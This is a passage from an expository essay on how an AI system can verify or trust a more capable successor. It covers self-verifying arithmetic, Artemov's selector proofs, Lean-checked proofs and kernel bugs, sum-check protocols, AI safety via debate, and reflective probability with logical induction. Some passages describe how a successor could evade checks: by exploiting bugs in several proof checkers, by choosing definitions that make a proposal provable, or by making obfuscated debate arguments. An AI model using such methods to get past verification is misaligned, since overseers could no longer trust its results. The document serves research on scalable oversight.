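A more drastic way to weaken the demand is to use a theory too weak for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply. In a series of articles that includes *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), the logician Dan Willard has constructed theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency by including it as an axiom. Adding such an axiom to ZFC makes it inconsistent, but Willard's theories remain consistent because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Some can still prove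 that every two numbers have a sum.

Multiplication matters because it produces long numbers quickly. Starting from 2, n doublings give a number with about n binary digits, while n squarings give one with about 2ⁿ digits. Gödel's argument requires codes for proofs that describe other proofs, and a theory without general multiplication cannot prove that all of these codes exist.

An agent with such a theory could hand over to an exact copy and still prove that the copy's axioms are consistent. But it could not prove that the products of value and probability that are summed to give expected utility always exist, although it could calculate particular ones. Proving consistency would also not be enough for the agent to trust the copy's conclusions. It would have to prove as well that a false conclusion would lead the copy into a contradiction, which takes more reasoning about codes.

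Whether a theory can verify itself also depends on the form of the proofs. In the theories that have addition, the consistency axiom covers only a restricted style of proof, in which lemmas cannot be freely reused. In 1994 Robert Solovay generalised a theorem of Pudlák's to show that, for ordinary proofs, self-verification fails even in theories that can prove little more than that every number has a next one.

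### Proving consistency case by case

Sergei Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) keeps PA as it is and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. It treats consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D does not end in a contradiction. A proof of the series consists of a procedure, called a selector, that turns any D into a proof of the statement about D, and a proof in PA that the selector always works.

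Artemov's selector uses partial definitions of truth, as the short certificates for Con(N) do. Given D, it finds how complex the formulas in D are, then repeats the argument behind those certificates with a definition of truth that covers formulas of that complexity. PA can verify that this produces a valid proof for every D. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the result to ZF. Its selector picks out the finitely many axioms that D uses, then relies on ZF's proof that those axioms are consistent.

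Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI is gone. Artemov considers the standard consistency formula, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", too strong because PA cannot exclude nonstandard numbers, which do not code real derivations.

A worthless selector also passes the formal test. It checks whether D is a proof of 0 = 1. If D isn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof that it isn't. If D is, the selector can still prove that it isn't, because anything follows from a contradiction. Grobner shows that this works for any theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise, so having a selector is no evidence that a theory is consistent.

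Artemov accepts this and requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument, which is a matter of judgement. He replies that logicians already use such judgement when they reject Rosser's formula, a contrived statement of consistency that PA can prove. This is a fair answer about what should count as expressing consistency, but relying on judgement means that an automatic proof checker could not tell the good selector from the worthless one.

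Logicians had raised similar doubts about earlier versions. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, thought that results of this kind had long been known. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post to the same list, called the notion very weak and compared it to Rosser's. Artemov answered that the post had criticised a different notion from the one proposed, but Riki replied that the proof offered for the real proposal was an informal version of the same argument. The note *serial discussion* objects that PA with serial proofs is no longer standard PA, and that the step from "PA proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1" to "n is not a proof of 0 = 1" needs reflection from outside.

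This last step matters most for a predecessor choosing a successor. Artemov proves that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so a suggester–verifier agent with a selector for its own theory would accept the same rewrites as before. It could rule out a contradiction in any particular derivation it is shown, but it needs a general guarantee about derivations it has not seen. The selector's proof for a derivation also has to identify that derivation, so for most derivations of a trillion symbols, the proof would be too long for a predecessor limited to a million symbols.

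Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof that another theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is the theory used by an exact copy of the predecessor, this condition holds trivially and the predecessor learns nothing new. If W contains T together with the axiom that T is consistent, no selector proof exists.

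## Checking each conclusion instead of trusting the reasoner

A predecessor that has no general guarantee about its successor can still check each of the successor's conclusions, often including ones it could never have found itself. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a programmer who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

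Formal proofs have the same asymmetry. A checker goes through the proof once, while someone searching for it has to choose among many possible next lines at every step. Checking can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof checker Lean has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that an attempt to compile the proof ran out of memory, and that compiling it succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

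Before acting on a checked proof, the predecessor has to trust the axioms and the checking program. It also has to know that the formal statement means what was intended. Confirming this can take a lot of work, as a case from October 2026 shows.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether n on–off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states ETH as the claim that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn).

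On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that refute it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both papers give a running time of 2 to the power of a constant times

n log log n / √(log n)

For large n, this exponent falls below cn however small c is. Both companies also supplied Lean proofs. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which still refutes ETH.

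The Lean proofs therefore established that the hypothesis is false, provided that the formal statements were right. People could accept this without following either argument, but they had to read the statements. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its printed one, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, and kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could check it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result for the slower running time.

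People also had to judge what counts as a step of computation. Both Lean proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers describe an ordinary computer. A volunteer, Carlos Toledo, pointed out that the argument connecting the two was informal, and in November he reported machine checks that close the gap. People still have to check by reading whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook definition, and some of the connecting steps are still in prose. Such steps are laborious to formalise even when no mathematician would doubt them. Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) is the claim that a computer can quickly compare strings bit by bit and combine the answers.

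A correct theorem may also be useless for the purpose at hand. The algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem is provably faster for sufficiently large inputs, but Szeider calculated that it just tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A predecessor would gain nothing by using it to schedule an electricity grid.

The proofs were also hard to understand. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams to examine and explain its paper, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a further simplification a month later. These simpler proofs let people see why the result holds, which checking a proof in Lean does not show.

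### Wrong statements and faulty checkers

Misstating a theorem is easy. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

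Reading the statement is harder when it depends on long definitions. The company Axiom formalised a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that someone would have to read to know what the proof establishes. The strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a careless error would probably have made the theorem false. That is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, but it would be weak evidence that a successor had not chosen its definitions to make a proposal provable.

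Sometimes the Lean code concerns a different theorem. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed it did.

The successor's explanation may be wrong even when the statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a proof that used the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers also found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, including a lemma whose printed version makes a stronger claim than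 its Lean version. A predecessor can therefore act on the checked theorem, but it should check any lemma from the written explanation before reusing it.

The checker can also be at fault. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof has to pass. The kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. An independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the proof.

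Running several checkers is still worthwhile, because a false proof then has to exploit a separate fault in each. An AI system specialising in security later found further errors in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one. But the usual argument for independent checkers assumes that their faults rarely coincide, and a capable successor could search for a proof that exploits a fault in each. The Collatz proof was built this way. Even so, Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

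### Systems that verify their own replacements

A better response to faulty checkers is to prove the checker correct. If the predecessor could prove its successor's checker correct, it could also replace its own checker.

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the step from "provable" to "true" in HOL4. HOL4 is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, a logic that can generalize about properties and functions as well as objects. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, similar to the inaccessible cardinal used for the ladder of theories above ZFC. Under this assumption, HOL4 can build a model of higher-order logic inside itself and prove that every theorem of the logic is true in the model. For a given φ, it can show that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so it can infer φ from the provability of φ.

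This working code implements one step in a sequence of systems, each of which can trust the weaker one below it. The outer system has an assumption that the inner one lacks, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Fallenstein and Kumar also used an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals to implement a form of parametric polymorphism, the method that lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself for a limited number of steps.

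They did not build a program that replaced itself. An anonymous reviewer noted that the paper contained no case study and apparently no executable proof checker inside the logic, which self-updating programs would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed and said that a follow-up project was progressing slowly because HOL itself needed further development. He added that the aim was to encourage better tools for verifying adaptive systems, and that nobody planned to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

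Verified checkers have since become practical. *Candle* (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell, describes a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that is proved correct down to its machine code. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, uses the proof assistant Coq to verify a checker for Coq's own core. The proof has to assume that every well-typed computation in Coq's logic terminates. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem Coq cannot prove the assumption.

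In 2026, Breitner created con-leche, a verified checker for Lean. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, people used con-leche to check it. An older project, lean4lean, aims to verify both Lean's rules and the program that applies them. De Moura reports that lean4lean's unverified part had the same bug as the official kernel, and that completing the verification would have exposed it.

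T can prove that a new checker accepts only valid proofs in T, because this is an ordinary statement about what a program does. The predecessor can therefore switch to a faster checker, knowing that it will accept nothing the old one would reject in principle. Verifying the checker does not show whether the theorems of T are true.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar standard to programs that modify themselves. A proposer, which may be a language model, suggests a change together with a proof that the change meets a stated policy. A small gate checks the proof and accepts or rejects the change. Like the suggester in the suggester–verifier agent, the proposer does not need to be trusted.

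Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One proposed change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 by multiplication. The policy requires everything that already worked to give the same result as before, so (+ 1 2) must still give 3. Lean checks a proof that the change meets this requirement, and the gate admits the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result, and the gate rejects it because no such proof exists.

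The system can change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up, and Lean's kernel stays fixed. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because every change comes with its own proof and the policy compares new behaviour with old, so the system never has to prove its own theory sound. But requiring changes to preserve old results rules out many improvements. Under this policy, a grid controller could not adopt a scheduler that chose better settings than the old one in a situation the old one already handled. A more permissive policy would have to define "better", and Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can work at all.

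### Conclusions too long to read

Some conclusions have no proof short enough for the predecessor to read. The predecessor can still check many of them through an interactive proof, in which it asks the successor questions that the successor cannot predict.

The sum-check protocol, by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, lets a successor prove how many settings of some switches satisfy a list of conditions. A tiny case has two switches, x and y, and the single condition "x or y is on". Write 1 for on and 0 for off. The polynomial

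g(x, y) = x + y − xy

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, so the count is the sum of g over the four settings. The two systems agree to calculate modulo 101, which means keeping only remainders after division by 101. The predecessor accepts only polynomials of the form ax + b.

1. The successor claims that the count is 3. It sends s(x) = x + 1, which it says equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
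2. The predecessor checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and calculates s(37) = 38.
3. The successor now has to show that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 38. It sends t(y) = 37 − 36y, which it says equals g(37, y).
4. The predecessor checks that t(0) + t(1) = 37 + 1 = 38. It picks another random number, say 5, and finds that t(5) = −143, which is 59 modulo 101. It calculates g(37, 5) for itself, also gets 59, and accepts.

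Suppose the successor claims a count of 4 instead. To pass step 2, it has to send a wrong polynomial, such as 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of this form agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of x. At 37 the wrong one gives 75 and the right one gives 38, so the successor's next claim is also false. It has one more chance that a wrong polynomial will agree with the right one at the chosen value before the predecessor compares its answer with g. Counting both chances, the predecessor accepts the false count with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

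A real case might have 100 switches and 400 conditions. The exchange then takes 100 rounds, and with a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the predecessor would miss a false claim with probability below one in 10²⁵. It does not have to examine the roughly 10³⁰ possible settings of the switches.

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a verifier with random numbers and a modest amount of time (bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can be convinced of true "yes" answers and almost never of false ones. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded in the same way, however long it takes. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves, even when the number of possible games is enormous.

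The theorem places no such limit on the successor's work, which may be far greater than that of finding the answer. The question must also be precise enough to turn into a polynomial. The successor must not be able to predict the random numbers, or it could choose wrong polynomials that agree with the right ones at the points the predecessor will check.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check answers to questions that only human judgement can settle. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who wins. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may have to rule only on their final point of disagreement.

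If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with a modest amount of time can decide any problem in PSPACE. A judge who checks a single written argument can decide only problems in NP, the class that contains the search for 300 mutual friends. The extra power comes from the alternating turns, because the claim that the first debater has a reply to every objection has the same structure as the claim that the first player in a game has a winning answer to every move.

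Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small model that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters who saw the whole image chose them.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation to answer a dishonest one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). A procedure for answering the question might take a million steps, some of which call for human judgement. One debater writes out the result of every step, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater can win by carrying out the procedure, even against an opponent with exponentially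 more computing power.

The guarantee assumes that such a procedure exists and that a person could judge its steps correctly. Human judgements may vary at random, as long as small changes in their probabilities have only a small effect on the final answer.

A debater who is free to choose how to divide up the question can also make an obfuscated argument. The debater splits a false claim into a hundred smaller ones, at least one of which is false, so that nobody can tell where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the faulty step.

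In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the second debater, called the estimator, instead assigns a probability to each smaller claim. The first debater then has to pick one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If the estimator gives each of the hundred claims a probability of 99 per cent, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent, so the conclusion is in doubt. The first debater gains nothing on average by disputing a claim at random, because the individual estimates are reasonable.

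The estimator can do this with about as much computation as its opponent. However, a true conclusion that depends on a hundred uncertain steps would look just as doubtful. The guarantee therefore assumes that an honest debater can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Many long mathematical proofs lack this property, since a single false step can invalidate them.

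Experiments with language models have given some support to debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it on reading comprehension in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debaters who had read a story argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help. Human judges reached 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without help.

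These debaters had information that the judges lacked, which is different from reasoning better about the same information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On every kind of task they tried, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and programming questions, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. A predecessor with a stronger successor is often in this second situation, where the evidence for debate is weaker. Both studies also used models far less capable than those of late 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to how current debaters and judges would perform.

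### From checked conclusions to a general rule

Many of a successor's conclusions have no formal statement to check. "Line 14 will carry less than its rated load under this model of the grid" can be formalised, but "this model of the grid is accurate" and "it is fair to cut off the factories first" cannot, at least not in a way that settles whether they are true. Soares largely agreed with a reviewer who thought that people will most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

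Checking also reduces the benefit the predecessor hoped to gain. If a successor makes a thousand decisions a second and each proof takes a second to check, a thousand copies of the checker must run continuously. The successor also has to produce a proof for every decision, even when it could have found a good action quickly without one.

The obvious way to reduce this work is to stop checking once the successor has an established method of producing valid proofs. This leads back to the problem Weaver calls naturalistic trust, in which machine M cannot derive A from its assistant's report that A is provable. Designers could let M act on such reports anyway, but to show that this rule is good, M would need the reflection schema for every A it might act on.

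The same applies to a rule such as "accept whatever passes the checker", even if the predecessor has verified every line of the checker's code.

Interactive proofs avoid this difficulty for some claims, such as counts. M can prove, from elementary facts about polynomials, that the sum-check protocol will almost always reject a false count, whoever sends it and however they arrived at it. This proof doesn't involve provability, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. M can therefore adopt a general rule of accepting counts that pass the protocol, with a small, known probability of error. If the assistant instead uses an interactive proof to show that a trillion-symbol proof of A exists, M avoids reading that proof but still learns only that A is provable.

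## Replacing proof with probability

Weaver's machine M cannot infer A from a report that A is provable, but it could still assign A a high probability, which is enough for many decisions. An electricity grid operator can reasonably act on forecasts that are right 99 times in 100 if the occasional error does little damage. A predecessor might therefore assign probabilities to its successor's conclusions instead of trying to prove them. It would trust the successor about a statement φ if learning that the successor assigns φ a high probability would lead it to do the same.

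Standard probability theory cannot model a predecessor in this position. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, since anything implies a true statement. An ideal reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016). Such a reasoner would have nothing to learn from a successor whose only advantage was more time to think.

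Self-reference also remains a problem, because the predecessor has to assign probabilities to statements about its own later probabilities. A sentence that mentions its own probability can lead to a contradiction, much as the liar paradox does.

### A probability function that describes itself

Tarski proved that a consistent theory cannot define truth for its own language. His proof relies on the liar sentence, which states that it is false. Logicians usually avoid the contradiction by defining truth for each language in a stronger one, or by leaving some sentences without a truth value. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found the second option unsatisfying because it also leaves many harmless statements undefined. They instead gave the language a symbol P for the system's own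 probabilities. MIRI describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

The probabilities have to be coherent. Roughly, this means that P(φ) is the weighted share of possible worlds in which φ is true, where every world satisfies the axioms of a base theory such as ZFC. Theorems then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. The probabilities should also describe themselves correctly, and the obvious way to require this is

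a < P(φ) < b  if and only if  P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b. The P inside the quotation marks is the symbol in the language, while the others stand for the actual probabilities.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that no coherent P meets this requirement, using a sentence G that states "P(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, the requirement gives "P(G) < 1" probability 1. That statement is G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, and the requirement, read from right to left, implies that P(G) < 1, which is also a contradiction.

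Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

This is the outer reflection principle that came up in the discussion of the procrastination paradox. The sentence H, defined as "P(H) < 0.5", shows how the principle avoids the contradiction. If P(H) were 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to "0.2 < P(H) < 0.4". H would follow, so P(H) would have to be 1. If P(H) were 0.7, the principle would give probability 1 to "0.6 < P(H) < 0.8", which makes H false, so P(H) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5.

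With P(H) at exactly 0.5, the principle gives probability 1 to "0.49 < P(H) < 0.51", to "0.499 < P(H) < 0.501", and so on. Each interval contains numbers on both sides of 0.5, so none settles whether H is true. If the principle allowed intervals that include their endpoints, one could shrink to the single value 0.5, and H would then be false. The system can therefore know its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly.

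The proof that such a P exists goes as follows:

1. Add the symbol P to the language, and consider the set of all coherent ways to assign probabilities to its sentences. The average of any two members of this set is also a member, and the set is closed and compact, which roughly means that it has no missing edges.
2. For each assignment Q in the set, list every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" when P stands for Q. The list is a complete description of Q.
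3. Match Q with all the assignments in the set that give probability 1 to everything on its list. There is always at least one, because interpreting the symbol P as Q makes the whole list true.
4. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some assignment is matched with itself. It gives probability 1 to its own description, as the reflection principle requires.

The last step also depends on the intervals being open, because Kakutani's theorem requires the matching to be preserved under limits. If a sequence of assignments approaches Q, and Q gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, then the assignments late in the sequence do too. With closed intervals, Q's probability for φ could equal an endpoint, and the assignments could approach it from outside without ever entering the interval.

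### Why no program can compute it

The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains why no program can calculate one. Suppose a program could calculate a coherent P for PA to any precision. For each sentence, we could run it until its answer was precise enough to rule out either 0 or 1. Theorems have probability 1, so the program would rule out 0 for every theorem, and it would rule out 1 for every sentence that PA refutes. This would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

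The same work constructs a self-describing P that a computer could calculate if it had an oracle, a device that determines whether any program will eventually stop. The definition of P begins with a search for a proof that P does not behave in some particular way. If the search finds one, P behaves that way, making the proved statement false. A consistent base theory therefore proves very little about P, which makes P less useful to an agent that wants to reason about its own probabilities. One commenter thought this acceptable, since the agent could still learn about P by observing particular values of P and updating on them.

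Another drawback is that the weaker principle gives probability 1 to a set of statements that cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* gives a proof, due to Benja Fallenstein, that uses the sentence G again. P(G) has to be 1, because any lower value would give G probability 1. By reflection, "P(G) > 0.9" has probability 1, as do "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on. "P(G) < 1" also has probability 1, because that is what G means. Together, these statements put P(G) below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, which is possible only if nonstandard numbers exist.

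The system therefore gives probability 0 to the possibility that 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the whole numbers. This allows the procrastination paradox, since an agent can be certain that a button will be pressed even if it is not pressed at time 0, 1, 2 or any later time in that sequence. The proof assumes that if each statement in an infinite series has probability 1, the probability that all of them are true is also 1. Fallenstein's result does not hold for a weaker kind of probability that guarantees this only for finitely many statements.

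### Löb's theorem for probabilities

This logic nevertheless shows that the Löbian obstacle depends on proof. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces provability, so the theorem does not prevent a system from trusting itself. A probabilistic version of the theorem would state:

If the system is certain that "if P(φ) ≥ 0.95, then φ", then it is certain of φ.

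The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The system gives it probability 0, so by the reflection principle the system is certain that P(0 = 1) is less than 0.95. It is therefore certain of "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.95, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. By contrast, Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving the corresponding statement about proof, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

The usual derivation of Löb's theorem breaks down at line 5, which applies the third provability condition, □L → □□L. If P(L) is at least 0.91, the system may be certain only of something slightly weaker, such as P(L) ≥ 0.90. The self-referential sentence L has to allow for this loss, so it becomes "if P(L) ≥ 0.90, then φ". The derivation then reaches "if P(L) ≥ 0.91, then φ" at line 7. This is weaker than L because it leaves out probabilities between 0.90 and 0.91, so the step to line 8 fails. The gap can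 be arbitrarily small but not zero.

Giving up Löb's theorem also has a disadvantage, because the argument that two FairBots cooperate relies on it and so does not carry over directly to agents that act on probabilities.

The absence of an obstacle is still a weak reason for trust. A system could be certain that it believes no contradiction and still assign poor probabilities to everything else. A predecessor needs some assurance that the statements to which its successor assigns high probability are usually true, and it needs a method that a computer can run.

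### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises those probabilities each day. A slower process lists theorems as it proves them. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A good inductor should assign high probabilities to many true statements long before this process proves them.

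Garrabrant and colleagues define a good inductor using a market. The probability of φ is the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to determine what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader can buy one share a day, and from the day the theorem is published, each purchase earns 50 cents. Traders can also profit from statements that are never settled. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, a trader might buy 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in any world where "φ or ψ" is true.

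A trader's wealth is measured by valuing its shares under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Traders may react to today's prices, which could make it impossible to set prices that no trader can exploit. Take the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought the share whenever it cost less than 50 cents, and sold it otherwise, would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires a trader's purchases to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. Like the open intervals in Christiano's logic, this rule prevents anyone from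 acting on an exact value.

The algorithm simulates the traders and gives each a budget, so that none can bankrupt the rest. Each day it includes more traders, combines their orders into those of a single large firm, and sets prices at which the firm cannot make unlimited gains. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

All of this is computable. That is consistent with the proof that no program can calculate coherent probabilities, because the inductor's probabilities need not be coherent on any particular day. Each probability approaches a limit, and the limits are coherent, but no program can determine in general how close a probability is to its limit.

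### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

The criterion implies that an inductor learns patterns. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although PA cannot prove this in general. For each n, PA does prove the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", but the only way to prove it may be to run the program for an enormous time. If the inductor kept doubting such statements, a trader could buy them at low prices and profit once they were proved. The inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

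Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan often stated results without proof, and after verifying enough of them, Hardy could begin to trust the rest. A predecessor would ideally come to trust its successor in a similar way, but the theorem applies only when an efficient program can generate the claims and every claim is a theorem. A successor that needs far more computing time than its predecessor does not satisfy the first condition.

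When a sequence of statements has no pattern that an inductor could use in time, the inductor learns how often the statements are true. For instance, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7, if no efficient method predicts these digits.

### What an inductor expects of its later beliefs

Three theorems relate an inductor's probabilities today to its later ones. Let n be today and m a later day, possibly far in the future. Let Pₙ and Pₘ be the inductor's probabilities on those days, and Eₙ and Eₘ its expected values. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long calculation. The sign ≈ means that, for sequences of statements or quantities that an efficient program can write down, the difference between the two sides approaches 0 as n grows.

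*Expected future expectations:* Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X))

Once an inductor has learned how its expectations work, its estimate of X today equals what it expects to estimate later. For example, it will not estimate X at 0.2 today while expecting to estimate it at 0.6 tomorrow.

*No expected net update:* Pₙ(φ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φ))

The same is true of probabilities. Suppose today's price for φ were 10 cents, while the market's expected price for day m were 30 cents. A trader could buy φ for 10 cents and sell, for 30 cents, a contract that pays whatever φ costs on day m. On that day it could sell φ, use the money to settle the contract, and keep the 20-cent difference. Efficient traders could repeat this without limit if such gaps persisted.

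*Self-trust:* Eₙ(1(φ) × Ind(Pₘ(φ) > p)) ≳ p × Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φ) > p))

Here 1(φ) equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a soft threshold that equals 0 when Pₘ(φ) is at most p, rises steadily above p, and reaches 1 when Pₘ(φ) exceeds p by a small margin δ. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that approaches 0". If we ignore the soft edge and divide both sides by the expected value on the right, the theorem means that the probability of φ, given that the later probability exceeds p, is at least about p.

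For example, let φ be the statement that the digit of pi in position 2ⁿ is a 7. φ is easy to write down, but for large n nobody knows how to calculate the digit in the time available on day n. The inductor currently assigns φ a probability of 0.1. It predicts that it will have calculated the digit by day m and that its probability will then be either 0.99 or 0.01, but it is uncertain which.

Let q be its current probability that the later figure will be 0.99. No expected net update requires

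0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.1

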